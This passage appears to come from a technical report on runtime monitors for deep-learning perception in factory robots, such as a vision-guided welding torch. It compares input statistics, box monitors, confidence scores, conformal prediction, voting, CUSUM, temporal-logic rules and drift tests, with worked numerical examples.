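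Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues point out in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* that monitors are software and need testing too. They argue that checking whether a monitor recognises artificially altered data is easier than checking a network's accuracy on all plausible inputs, which is a practical reason to test this way. Such a test can show that a blur detector detects blur, but it cannot give the coverage figure that a safety target requires. The 2023 results therefore leave the monitor's coverage of wrong weld verdicts unknown.

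### Comparing the image with the training data

An OOD check takes its limits from the training images. The DLR team's version, which they built for the same drone, reduces each image to four numbers between 0 and 1. The team chose the four properties after interviewing experts on machine perception:

- **Brightness** is the average grey value of the pixels, divided by the maximum of 255. Very low or high values suggest a badly exposed image.
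- **Saturation** is the average strength of the colours, also divided by 255. Haze tends to lower it.
- **Entropy** stands in for contrast, which has no standard formula. It measures how evenly the pixels spread over the 256 possible grey values.
- **Edge amount** is the share of pixels where brightness changes abruptly. A Laplace filter, which responds to such changes, runs over the grey image, and every pixel with a response of at least 25 counts as an edge.

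If $p(i)$ is the share of pixels with grey value $i$, then

$$\text{entropy} = -\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=0}^{255} p(i)\,\log_2 p(i).$$

This is 0 for a uniformly grey image and 1 for an image that uses all 256 values equally.

The team computes the four numbers for every training image and fits a beta distribution to each property. A beta distribution covers the interval from 0 to 1, and two parameters set its shape. The team then chooses a quantile beyond which there were too few training images to trust the network. Dario and colleagues, who reuse the method, give 1% as an example. In operation, the monitor computes the same four numbers for each image and flags the image if any of them falls beyond its quantile.

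Suppose the torch's training images have an average brightness of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The matching beta distribution has both parameters equal to 12. Cutting off 1% at each end leaves a permitted range of about 0.27 to 0.73, so an image with a brightness of 0.2 raises an alarm.

The quantile also determines how often ordinary images raise false alarms. If 1% is cut off at each end of all four properties, and the properties vary independently, the monitor flags $1-0.98^4 = 7.8\%$ of images just like the training images. At 10 images a second, that is one alarm every 1.3 s. For the torch, only one image in 288,000 may raise a false alarm, so each of the eight tails could contain no more than one image in 2.3 million. Hardly any training set is large enough to show the shape of a distribution that far out, so the limits would depend almost entirely on the beta curve being the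 right shape. Renault's approach of placing the limit where performance drops avoids this problem but requires a test campaign.

Separate limits also miss unusual combinations. If the bright images in the training set all have many edges, a bright image with few edges is odd even when both numbers are within range. To catch such cases the DLR team uses the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(v) = \sqrt{(v-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(v-\mu)},$$

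where $v$ contains the image's four numbers, $\mu$ contains their averages over the training images, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the properties vary together. The monitor flags an image when $d(v)$ exceeds a cut-off. A lower cut-off should improve the network's performance on the images that remain, but it leaves the machine without an answer more often.

For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens, a good stand-in for the torch's dirty lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy barely changed, but the edge amount never rose above 0.01, while on flights inside the ODD it never fell below 0.1. Any limit between those values would have separated the taped flight from the others, and a monitor without the edge measure would probably have missed the fault. However, the team compared the distributions after the flight and did not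 evaluate the quantile limits themselves. Three layers of tape are also a severe fault, and a thin film of grease might be much harder to detect.

These checks need only the image and a few passes over its pixels, but the faint reflection that pulls the torch's offset to one side would barely change any of the four numbers. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of the field, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) find that simple image statistics work well for sensor defects, lighting and weather but poorly for changes in what the image shows. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress the training images and rebuild them, may do better. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so it might detect a new blue clamp. However, it learns its own features, so it may rebuild an image well even if the monitored network handles that image poorly.

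Even a perfect OOD check would miss some errors. Guérin and colleagues showed this by giving a simulated monitor correct labels for which images came from outside the training distribution. They tested it with two network designs, mixing ordinary test images with each of 27 sets of outside images. In some sets, the outside images showed classes the network had never learned, so the network got them all wrong and the monitor rejected them all. The monitor's median recall for the network's errors was still below 0.93 in these sets, because the network also made mistakes on ordinary images, which the monitor accepted. Recall was lower still for brightened, blurred or pixelated images and for adversarial attacks, which are images altered on purpose to fool a network. In those sets, the monitor also rejected many correct answers.

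It is unclear which inputs a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) check should reject. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of photographs in steps, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, but these figures don't establish when the photographs became OOD. With a labelled test set, researchers can determine whether a classifier got an image wrong, so Guérin and colleagues argue that all monitors should be scored on the network's errors.

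### Looking inside the network

Finding errors on familiar-looking images takes evidence from the network itself. The box monitor, which Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, introduced for classifiers, is one of the simplest ways to get it:

1. Choose one or more layers near the network's output and run the training images through the network.
2. Keep the images that the network classifies correctly. For each class, record the values of the neurons in the chosen layer.
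3. Sort the recorded values into clusters of similar ones.
4. For each cluster, store the lowest and highest value of every neuron. These ranges form a box.
5. In operation, note the class that the network predicts and the current neuron values. Accept the answer if the values lie inside one of that class's boxes, and otherwise raise an alarm.

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, give an example with two neurons. Four images that the network correctly assigns to class 1 produce the values (0.08, 0.06), (0.18, 0.16), (0.70, 0.60) and (0.80, 0.70). Clustering splits them into two pairs, and each pair gets its own box. The first box runs from 0.08 to 0.18 for the first neuron and from 0.06 to 0.16 for the second. The other box runs from 0.70 to 0.80 and from 0.60 to 0.70. A new image that the network also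 assigns to class 1 produces (0.14, 0.13), which is inside the first box, so the monitor accepts it. Another produces (0.58, 0.56), which is in neither box, so the monitor raises an alarm. Without clustering, a single large box would have covered all four original images, and the monitor would have accepted both new ones.

A box requires storing only two numbers per neuron. On a laptop, Henzinger and colleagues' monitor took less than a millisecond per image even when it covered several layers, which fits easily into the torch's 0.1 s cycle. They also tried octagons, which fit the data more tightly but took 121 seconds on a test that took 2 seconds with boxes. Boxes on four layers also gave better results than octagons on one.

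The monitor is guaranteed to accept every image used to build it, but it is not guaranteed to catch the network's errors. A value outside the boxes did not occur in those images, but a value inside them does not prove that the network's answer is right. Engineers can enlarge the boxes to reduce false alarms at the risk of missing more errors, or shrink them for the opposite effect. Henzinger and colleagues enlarged theirs by 10% for a set of traffic signs that had too few training images per class.

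Wu and colleagues also build boxes around the internal values behind the network's wrong answers. In their example, the network mistakes two images of class 2 for class 1, and their values, (0.29, 0.28) and (0.39, 0.38), get a separate box. If a new value falls into both a "right" box and a "wrong" box, the verdict is "uncertain". A safety monitor with only two verdicts should probably treat that as an alarm. Many uncertain verdicts mean either that the boxes are too coarse or that the network's internal values do not separate right answers from wrong ones. Tuning the monitor will not fix the second problem, so it is worth checking for early.

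Guérin and colleagues measured how many errors a basic box monitor, without clustering, catches across their 54 combinations of image set and network. When they built the boxes from all training images, average recall was 0.75 and precision 0.68. Leaving out the images that the network had misclassified raised recall to 0.77 and had almost no effect on precision, so there is no reason to include them. One of their networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but misclassified images tend to be outliers, and a few outliers can greatly enlarge a box.

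A monitor with these figures misses 23% of the errors, and about a third of its alarms reject correct answers. The torch needs 99.9% coverage. The figures do not carry over directly, because the test sets contained far more foreign, corrupted and attacked images than would occur in a factory, but a box monitor alone is still unlikely to come near the target. An input check is also still needed. In a runway-detection experiment by Dario and colleagues, the DLR image properties caught far more of the errors than a box monitor did on most kinds of corrupted image.

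The torch would also need an adapted design, because its network outputs a number rather than a class. An engineer could divide the offsets into bands, build boxes for each band, and count a predicted offset as correct if it is within, say, 0.1 mm of the true one. Choosing the layer is largely trial and error. Ferreira and colleagues report that different layers and methods work best on different datasets, and that there are no settled guidelines for choosing between them.

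A box monitor gives every neuron in a layer the same weight, although only some may matter for a given answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* instead proposes that engineers first identify the internal features the output relies on and that the monitor then check for them. If the features are missing, the system should discard the answer, even if the image looks normal and the network's confidence is high. For the torch, this might catch an offset that the network produced without detecting the edges of the seam. An engineer could explain such an alarm, which is hardly possible when the alarm comes from a neuron value 0.02 outside its box.

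### Confidence scores, ensembles and conformal prediction

If a supplier delivers the network as a sealed unit, the monitor may have only its outputs to work with. A classifier usually computes a score $z_i$ for each class and converts the scores into numbers that add up to 1, with a formula called softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The simplest output check raises an alarm when the largest $p_i$ is below a threshold such as 0.9. It requires a single comparison. The formula makes the numbers look like probabilities, but it doesn't ensure that a network is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9, and networks are often confident when they are wrong. Henzinger and colleagues trained a network on three classes of clothing and then showed it a fourth. The network assigned most of the new images to one of the known classes with near certainty.

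Researchers have proposed many refinements, such as rescaling the scores before applying the formula. According to Ferreira and colleagues, these methods show promise on unfamiliar inputs but seem to do worse at detecting actual errors. Published results may also overstate their performance, which depends heavily on the threshold. Guérin and colleagues used the threshold that worked best on the test data for each scoring method, whereas an engineer has to set it before the machine runs. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones, however familiar the input is. A team should tune its threshold by the same standard, on recorded errors from the network it will use.

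The torch's network has no softmax scores, but an ensemble can estimate its uncertainty. Several networks process the same image, and the monitor raises an alarm if their offsets differ by too much. Five networks need about five times as much computation as one. Monte Carlo dropout is a variant that takes less work to build because it needs only one network. It switches off randomly chosen neurons, repeats the calculation several times and measures how much the answers vary. The repeated runs still take time, and Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the available approximations are either too slow or too unreliable for safety-critical use.

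Agreement between networks is weak evidence that their answer is correct when they were trained on the same images. If the networks did not learn to handle a certain reflection from those images, all five may report an offset of about 0.6 mm when the correct offset is zero. The monitor would then measure almost no disagreement and accept the answer.

Conformal prediction turns an uncertainty estimate into an interval with a statistical guarantee. The team takes $n$ labelled images that played no part in training. For each, it divides the network's error by an estimate $\sigma(x_i)$ of how difficult the image is, such as the spread of an ensemble:

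$$s_i = \frac{|y_i - f(x_i)|}{\sigma(x_i)},$$

where $y_i$ is the correct offset. To be right with probability $1-\alpha$, it sorts these scores and takes as $q$ the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. With 999 images and $\alpha = 0.01$, $q$ is the 990th smallest score. For a new image, the interval is

$$f(x) \pm q\,\sigma(x).$$

Suppose $q = 2$ and the torch can tolerate an error of 0.3 mm. The monitor accepts an image with $\sigma(x) = 0.05$ mm, because its interval is ±0.1 mm, but raises an alarm for an image with $\sigma(x) = 0.2$ mm, because its interval is ±0.4 mm. Without the difficulty estimate $\sigma(x)$, every image would get an interval of the same width, and the monitor would treat both images the same way.

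The guarantee that at least 99% of intervals will contain the correct offset is an average over all images, so most of the failures could still fall on reflective steel. It also assumes that new images come from the same conditions as the 999 labelled ones. This assumption fails when the lens is dirty, which is also when the monitor is most needed.

A check on a network's output is more useful when it relies on a different sensor. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that use a laser scanner or a second camera for this, and rate them as very powerful for tasks that involve geometry. The torch's task involves geometry, so a laser that measures the position of the seam could catch the 0.6 mm error directly. It would also satisfy the requirement for a check that does not depend on the network's camera. Simple sensors are little help in deciding whether a weld is sound, because that is mostly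 a matter of judgement.

### When to train a monitor

Some of these checks tie the monitor closely to one version of the network, which adds work whenever the team retrains it:

| Check | Access needed | Work per cycle | After retraining the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on conditions | Extra sensors or the image | A few comparisons | Test the limits again |
| DLR image properties | The image | A few passes over the pixels | Refit only if the training data changed |
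| Box monitor | Internal values | Two comparisons per neuron for each box | Rebuild the boxes |
| Confidence score | Output scores | One comparison | Tune the threshold again |
| Ensemble | The image and several networks | One run per network | Retrain the other networks if the data changed |
| Conformal prediction | The output and a difficulty estimate | Mostly the cost of the estimate | Recalibrate on labelled images |
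| Learned monitor | The image | One run of a second network | Relabel the examples and train again |

The learned monitor in the last row is a second network that predicts when the first will do badly. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, built one for a network that reads speed-limit signs with 98% accuracy. They applied every combination of five strengths of haze and five of blur to 4,110 photographs of signs, which gave 25 sets and 102,750 images. Then they ran the sign reader on each set and labelled the set by the reader's accuracy. The 15 sets with at least 70% accuracy were labelled as fit for normal driving. For the seven sets between 40% and 70%, the label meant that the car should slow down, and for the three below 40%, that it should stop or hand over to a person. The second network learned to predict the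 label from a single image and was right for 92% of the test images.

A monitor that always answered "normal" would have scored 60%, because 15 of the 25 sets had that label. The team mixed all the images before dividing them into training and test data, so differently altered copies of one photograph could end up in both, and the score on new photographs may well be lower. Above all, each label describes a whole set of images. The sign reader could misread up to 30% of the images in a "normal" set, and the monitor has not learned which ones.

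A learned monitor can handle combinations of factors better than separate limits can. For example, mild haze and mild blur may each be harmless but together make a sign unreadable. With only these two factors, though, a team could measure each directly and look up the result in a 25-entry table that anyone can inspect. Training a network makes more sense when there are too many factors for a table. Five factors at five strengths give 3,125 combinations, or 12.8 million images from the same 4,110 photographs. With that many combinations, the monitor is also much harder to test properly.

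A learned monitor adds considerable assurance work. It has no specification beyond its examples, so it brings back the problem it was supposed to solve. It may also fail on the same images as the network, and its behaviour depends on where the team sets the boundaries between labels. Vardal and colleagues warn that too many false warnings could lead people to ignore the monitor or turn it off. Training the main network to reject difficult inputs avoids the need for a second network, but Ferreira and colleagues note that every change to the monitor then requires retraining the whole model.

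A learned monitor would be worth considering for the torch only if simpler checks had missed the coverage target on recorded errors and the team could produce thousands of realistic, labelled failures. Even then, using the monitor to slow the torch down early would be safer than continuing to weld solely because the monitor detects no error.

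## Checking the near past: persistent errors, oscillation and drift

One suspicious image in the torch's cell may be a chance effect of lighting, but five in a row probably have a common cause. A monitor can also use the order of recent cycles to detect a swing, a jump or a slow rise. Kaakai and Raffi had no near-past results in 2023, so the evidence has to come from other work.

### Voting over recent cycles

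The simplest method is a $k$-of-$n$ vote, which raises an alarm when the present-time check has flagged at least $k$ of the last $n$ cycles. If the check flags each cycle independently with probability $p$, the chance of an alarm is

$$P = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}.$$

Suppose the torch's check flags 5% of the images the network gets right and 90% of those it gets wrong. A 3-of-5 vote then raises an alarm on 0.12% of windows in which the network gets all five images right and 99.1% of windows in which it gets all five wrong. At 36,000 images an hour, about 42 windows an hour raise false alarms, compared with 1,800 single images if each is checked alone. Neighbouring windows share four images and often raise alarms together, so the 42 windows amount to about 23 separate alarms.

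The vote adds a delay because confirmation takes at least three cycles. Once every image is bad, the probability that the vote has confirmed the fault is 73% after three images, 95% after four and 99.1% after five.

Even 23 false alarms an hour is far more than the torch's limit of one unnecessary stop per 8-hour shift. A 6-of-10 vote would cause about 0.4 unnecessary stops per shift, but it would confirm only 99.8% of faults within the torch's ten-image time limit, just short of the 99.9% target. The team could also keep the 3-of-5 vote and improve the check until it flags only 0.8% of good images. This is far easier than reducing the rate to one in 288,000, which would be necessary without a vote.

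All these figures assume independent cycles. Suppose instead that another false flag follows each false flag with probability 0.9, and that missed detections persist in the same way. The overall rates are still 5% and 90%, but the vote performs very differently:

| 3-of-5 vote | Independent cycles | Persistent flags and misses |
|---|---|---|
| Good windows that raise an alarm | 0.12% | 4.9% |
| Alarming windows per hour | 42 | 1,750 |
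| Separate false alarms per hour | 23 | 145 |
| Faults confirmed after five bad images | 99.1% | 90.2% |

In the right-hand column the vote barely helps, since the check alone would produce about 180 separate false alarms an hour. Five nearly identical images contain little more information than one. A team should therefore measure how often one flag follows another in its recordings before relying on the formula.

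The gains can be modest in practice. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitored a network that finds road users in laser scans, using statistics of the network's internal values. It compared a monitor that used one scan with one that used four, covering 1.5 s. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance. AUROC rose from 0.686 with one scan to 0.704 with four. With thresholds set to catch 95% of the scans in which the network missed something, the share of good scans flagged fell from 82% to 76%. A small learned network combined the scans, so this is not a direct test of voting, but the improvement is far smaller than the one shown in the independent column.

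A vote also discards correct alarms about isolated errors. That suits the torch, where the next offset can correct the previous one, but not Renault's inspection system, where a vote over successive welds could let a bad weld through because its neighbours were sound. A vote over several photographs of the same weld would make more sense there.

### Adding up small deviations

A vote counts a reading just over the limit the same as one far beyond it, and ignores a reading just under. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, uses the size of each deviation. Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, write it as

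$$G_t = \max\!\left(0,\; G_{t-1} + S_t - \mu_0 - \frac{\delta}{2}\right),$$

where $S_t$ is the current reading, $\mu_0$ is its normal average and $\delta$ is the smallest rise worth detecting. The monitor raises an alarm when $G_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. Normal readings drain the sum towards zero, while a lasting rise fills it.

For the torch, let $S_t$ be the gap between the network's seam position and the position measured by a separate laser. Suppose the gap normally averages 0.10 mm with a standard deviation of 0.05 mm, and the team wants to detect a rise to 0.20 mm. Then $\delta$ is 0.10 mm, and each cycle adds $S_t - 0.15$ to the sum. With $h = 0.32$ mm, one stray reading of 0.40 mm adds 0.25 mm without causing an alarm, and five readings at the normal average cancel it. A steady gap of 0.20 mm adds 0.05 mm per cycle, so the sum passes the threshold on the seventh cycle, although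 every reading is within the torch's 0.3 mm tolerance.

Darabi and colleagues prove limits on both kinds of mistake. The average time between false alarms is at least $e^{\omega h}$ cycles, where $\omega$ is about $\delta$ divided by the variance of the readings. The average delay after a rise of $\Delta\mu$ is at most

$$\frac{h}{\theta} + 1 + \frac{v}{\theta^2}, \qquad \theta = \Delta\mu - \frac{\delta}{2},$$

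where $v$ is the variance after the change. For the torch, $\omega$ is 40, so false alarms are at least 362,000 cycles apart on average, or about 10 hours. The average delay is at most 8.4 cycles.

The average delay does not show how many alarms come late. In this example, the sum would still be below the threshold after ten faulty readings about one time in ten. If the gap rises to 0.30 mm, the sum passes the threshold at about the third reading, and almost always by the tenth. The team should therefore check the delay for the smallest dangerous error as well as for the smallest detectable one.

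The false-alarm limit assumes independent readings without too many extreme values. Darabi and colleagues tested it in simulation on a network that estimates how a radio channel distorts a signal. They used the formula to set the threshold for 135 combinations of conditions and false-alarm targets, and met the target in 113. Most of the failures came when the radio signal was strong, because the network's own errors then dominated the readings and produced more extreme values than the formula allowed for. In the worst case, false alarms were five times as frequent as intended. Setting the threshold from the observed extremes met the target in 128 cases, and in all 135 with twice as much calibration data. In one run, this made detection about 22% slower. It therefore seems better to use the formula for a first guess and set the final threshold from recorded normal operation.

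In the same experiment, the effect of averaging depended on what the monitor measured. The main monitor tracked actual error by hiding some known test signals from the network and measuring how well the network reconstructed them. It flagged 82% of harmful conditions and 9% of harmless ones, and averaging over five windows improved this to 96% and 8%. Two other monitors measured only how unfamiliar the inputs or internal values were. With the same averaging, the share of harmless conditions they flagged rose from 31% and 34% to 53% and 60%. Averaging removes random noise, so a monitor that tends to flag harmless novelty does so more consistently.

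A simpler relative of CUSUM is a counter that goes up after a suspicious reading and down after a normal one, but never below zero. *Hardware Fingerprinting for the ARINC 429 Avionic Bus* (2020) uses one to detect foreign devices on an aircraft's data bus. According to its model, even if the check wrongly flagged 40% of messages, a counter threshold of 50 would make a false alarm during a 10-hour flight very unlikely. The bus carries about 610 messages a second, so the counter can reach 50 quickly. The torch gets only ten images a second. Even with 90% detection, the counter would take more than 6 s to reach 50, which is too slow because harm can follow after 2.0 s.

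### Oscillation and rules about the past

An oscillation can stay within its limits at every cycle, so the monitor has to look at how the output moves. It can count changes of direction among the last $n$ outputs:

$$C_t = \sum_{i=t-n+3}^{t} \mathbf{1}\big[(y_i-y_{i-1})(y_{i-1}-y_{i-2})<0\big].$$

The offsets 0.7, −0.7, 0.6 and −0.8 mm change direction twice, the most possible for four values. Harmless jitter can also produce a high count. If successive readings are independent noise, on average two-thirds of the readings between the first and last are peaks or troughs, so ten readings contain about five changes of direction. The monitor should therefore count a change only after the offset has moved back by a meaningful amount, such as 0.3 mm, from its last peak or trough.

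The speed of the swing also affects how well the monitor can detect it. A torch that swings back and forth once a second reverses only twice in a 1.0 s window, as it might during an ordinary correction. At ten images a second, the monitor cannot correctly measure a torch that swings back and forth more than five times a second.

The same idea works on a network's internal states. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) monitored networks that control robot arms. They extracted internal features that correspond to recognisable states or decisions, such as the decision to lower the arm next, and measured how often each feature switched on or off within a fixed window of recent frames. In one failed attempt, the arm hovered over a table while the feature for descending kept switching on and off.

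Temporal logic offers a precise way to write such rules. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic, such as $H_{[0,9]}$, meaning "at the current cycle and each of the nine before it". To forbid jumps of more than 0.3 mm between neighbouring images, the team writes

$$H_{[0,9]}\big(|y_t-y_{t-1}|\le 0.3\big).$$

The monitor can also calculate how close the machine came to breaking the rule:

$$\rho_t = \min_{0\le i\le 9}\big(0.3-|y_{t-i}-y_{t-i-1}|\big).$$

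If the largest recent jump was 0.25 mm, the margin $\rho_t$ is 0.05 mm. A negative margin means a violation.

Consistency rules fit the same language. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor for flickering, based on the rule that an object should not keep appearing and disappearing in successive frames. If $D_t$ means that the network detects the object at cycle $t$, the simplest version is

$$\neg\,(D_{t-2}\wedge\neg D_{t-1}\wedge D_t).$$

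This rule detects a one-frame gap only when the object returns, and never raises an alarm if the object stays missing. A stricter rule would require the network to keep detecting an object for some time after it was last seen, unless the object could have left the picture. The torch's seam cannot leave the picture during a weld, so the rule can be strict in that case.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tests temporal-logic rules on a network that detects road users. During one episode of glare, the network missed a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames, although the person was clearly visible before and after. The monitor caught 29 of 31 such silent failures and raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. If the 31 cases are independent, they establish with 95% confidence only that coverage is at least about 81%. The paper attributes the two misses to a gap in the specification rather than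 to the monitor, but they still count against coverage because the specification is part of the monitor.

Rules also need trustworthy inputs, but many useful rules refer to distances that a camera does not measure directly. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) estimates these quantities from images and uses conformal prediction to allow for the error. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, estimating the current values and assembling the history from them gave tighter guarantees over short windows. Over long windows, directly estimating the margin by which the rule was met or broken gave guarantees up to four times tighter. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and Hammer, 2026) defines rules over a learned representation of each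 image instead of physical quantities. These rules can describe scenes that are hard to measure, but the machine's safety then depends on another learned component.

Repetitive work allows a stronger comparison, because each cycle should resemble the last. The ADDX Chair, a research programme whose partners include Airbus, built such a monitor for robots that load and unload pallets. The monitor records joint positions 125 times a second and builds a reference movement from as few as five cycles. It then measures how far each new cycle is from the reference using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one recording to match another. The method tolerates uneven pace and about 28% missing data. Because it compares whole cycles, it could detect a bad weld by the torch but probably not in time to prevent it.

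### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A window can also show that the images as a group no longer resemble normal ones. *WATCH* (2025) traces this statistical problem back at least to Abraham Wald's sequential test of 1945. Because a monitor repeats its test at every cycle, a 1% false-alarm rate at ten images a second would flag about 360 good images an hour.

Conformal martingales are designed for repeated testing. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) compares the method to a gambler who bets that the data are not all drawn from the same source. It works as follows:

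1. Give each image a score $s_t$ for how unusual it looks, such as its distance from the training images.
2. Rank the score among all scores so far. The p-value $p_t$ is roughly the share of scores at least as high, with ties broken at random.
3. Start with a capital of $M_0 = 1$ and multiply it at each cycle by a payoff that is large when $p_t$ is small, for example

$$M_t = M_{t-1}\cdot\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p_t}}.$$

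4. Raise an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$.

The payoff averages 1 if all p-values are equally likely, so the bet is fair while nothing has changed. The probability that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$, however long the monitor runs. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) gives the example of a threshold of 100, which limits the chance of any false alarm in the whole stream to 1%. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by five, so three in a row would take it from 1 to 125 and raise an alarm.

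With this payoff, however, the capital typically shrinks by about 18% per normal image instead of staying near 1. After 1,000 normal images, or less than two minutes of welding, it would take about 123 images with a p-value of 0.01 to reach the threshold. That is 12 s, which is far too long for the torch. The same Python package includes a version that keeps placing new bets, which makes it more sensitive to late changes.

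The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that in normal operation every order of the scores is equally likely. Consecutive images from one camera clearly violate this because they resemble their neighbours and the steel heats up during a weld. The test may then correctly detect that the order matters and raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. Taking one image per part, at the same point in each weld, would bring the data closer to the assumption, but the test could then detect only slower changes.

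Images from after a change also join the pool against which later images are ranked, so the new condition gradually starts to look normal. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes how to avoid this by comparing every image with a fixed reference set. However, p-values that share one reference set are not independent, so the standard proof no longer applies. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) restores the guarantee by calculating how likely each rank is, given the earlier ones. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reuses a frozen reference set without such a proof and presents its false-alarm rate as an empirical result, checked on 50 streams without a change.

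A lifetime limit on false alarms may not be the right target for a factory. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) distinguishes it from the older measure, the average time to a false alarm. A limit of one unnecessary stop per shift is closer to the older measure, which CUSUM controls directly. Martingales seem most useful for deciding whether the data used to calibrate the other checks still apply.

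### Choosing the window length

In *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*, Grambow, Fenner and colleagues (2025) show how much the window can matter on industrial robots. A learned network controlled one robot, which inserted plugs in electric stoves. Two others used conventional control; one drove screws into battery housings and the other polished castings. Sensors recorded forces, positions and speeds 500 times a second. The team trained an autoencoder for each task on normal runs only (20, 140 and 30, respectively) and tested it on 140 runs with deliberate faults.

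The monitor detected four of the five plug faults with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The hardest to detect was a displaced target, which changed the forces only slightly. On that fault, a window of 500 samples (1.0 s) reached an AUROC of 0.78, while windows of 0.1 and 0.2 s stayed below 0.4. This supports the view that subtle faults need longer windows, but the comparison used only ten runs, and the short windows may have had other problems, since an AUROC below 0.5 is worse than guessing.

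Even with a longer window, the monitor performed close to chance at detecting a missing screw, and it could not detect several polishing faults because normal polishing forces varied so much. Thresholds were also hard to set. When someone pushed the plug robot, the AUROC was almost perfect, but the F1 score was 0.54 with a threshold set from normal runs and 0.99 with the best possible threshold. In live use, small differences in starting position caused false alarms.

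The fault sets the minimum length of the window, and the time left before the fallback must begin sets the maximum. For the torch, reasonable starting points might be:

| Fault | What the window has to contain | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent wrong offset | Enough images to outweigh stray flags | 0.5 to 1.0 s |
| Two swings a second | Several changes of direction | 1.0 s |
| Lens that gets dirty over a minute | A shift larger than the noise | CUSUM, with no fixed window |
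| Lamp that fades over weeks | Many shifts of production | Offline analysis |

A window that is too short causes repeated nuisance alarms, many of which clear within a few cycles and leave no fault to find. Lengthening the window helps only if it becomes longer than the typical run of false flags. If the window is too long, the monitor confirms deliberately introduced faults after the deadline. *BoundAD* (2026) explains that this delay occurs because an anomaly may have little effect on the result until it fills enough of the window. A window that is too long can also keep the alarm on after the fault has gone.

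No single window length suits every fault, so it makes sense to run several. Ahmed and colleagues averaged each feature's activity over a short, a middle and a long window and required three consecutive high scores for an alarm. Without this memory, AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.13 on two sets of simulated tasks. On a real robot that placed a pot and lid on a stove, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator intervened, and raised one false alarm. Using several windows creates more chances for false alarms, but Darabi and colleagues' rule would raise the torch's threshold by only about 0.03 mm for three CUSUMs instead of one.

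Tests on robots can make windowed monitors look better than they are. A successful run usually ends as soon as the task is done, while a failed one continues to the time limit and gives the monitor longer to raise an alarm. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared a published monitor called FIPER with a clock that used no sensors. The comparison used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that triggered no alarm. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks, scoring 0.971 against 0.712 on one of them, but it never did significantly better than FIPER on a measure that rewards early alarms.

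This affects how to read other results. For example, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports 96% detection and 14% false alarms for Sentinel, a monitor that partly relies on the consistency of a robot's actions over time. Li and colleagues included Sentinel's recordings in their audit of 25 sets of recordings from three projects. In 21 of the sets, run length alone could give a balanced accuracy of at least 0.76. Ahmed and colleagues checked for the effect and found that a rule based on elapsed time raised its alarms much later than their monitor. For the torch, the team can avoid the problem by scoring good and bad welds over the same length of time.

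### Where slow drift begins

The near past covers only the period in which an alarm can still prevent the harm that a particular fault is about to cause. A lamp that fades over weeks needs maintenance rather than an emergency stop, and the evidence is spread over millions of images. The offline monitor should detect this kind of fault, because it can compare whole shifts and use the results of later inspections.

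Slow drift still affects the online monitor. Suppose the average gap between the torch network's output and the laser's measurement grows from 0.10 to 0.14 mm over several months. Each individual gap may still be tolerable, but the CUSUM from the earlier example would now raise an alarm about every 20 s. The monitor would seem oversensitive to the operators, who might raise its threshold. An offline comparison of shift averages would reveal the rise long before that.

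If the offline monitor recalculates the online monitor's normal average every week from the previous week's data, the average shifts along with any slow deterioration, which then never raises an alarm. The team should keep a fixed reference from when it commissioned the cell, and change it only after inspecting parts and confirming that the network still performs well.

Retraining the network automatically after a drift alarm is even riskier. Darabi and colleagues let their network adapt to new conditions without correct answers to learn from, and after 200 steps its error had grown by a factor of 1.2 to 5.4. A separate acceptance test rejected 91 of 147 attempted updates. Evidence from working systems is also scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* covers 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, and only nine evaluate it in live production.

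## Checking the near future: forecasting a violation before it happens

In the torch example, harm can follow 2.0 s after the first wrong output, so an alarm raised at the limit still leaves time for a 1.0 s stop. Suppose instead that the torch damages the part as soon as its offset passes the limit of 1.0 mm. The offset is now 0.7 mm and rising by 0.2 mm a second, so it will reach the limit in 1.5 s, and the stop must begin within 0.5 s. A present-time check would raise its alarm only at the limit, 1.0 s too late.

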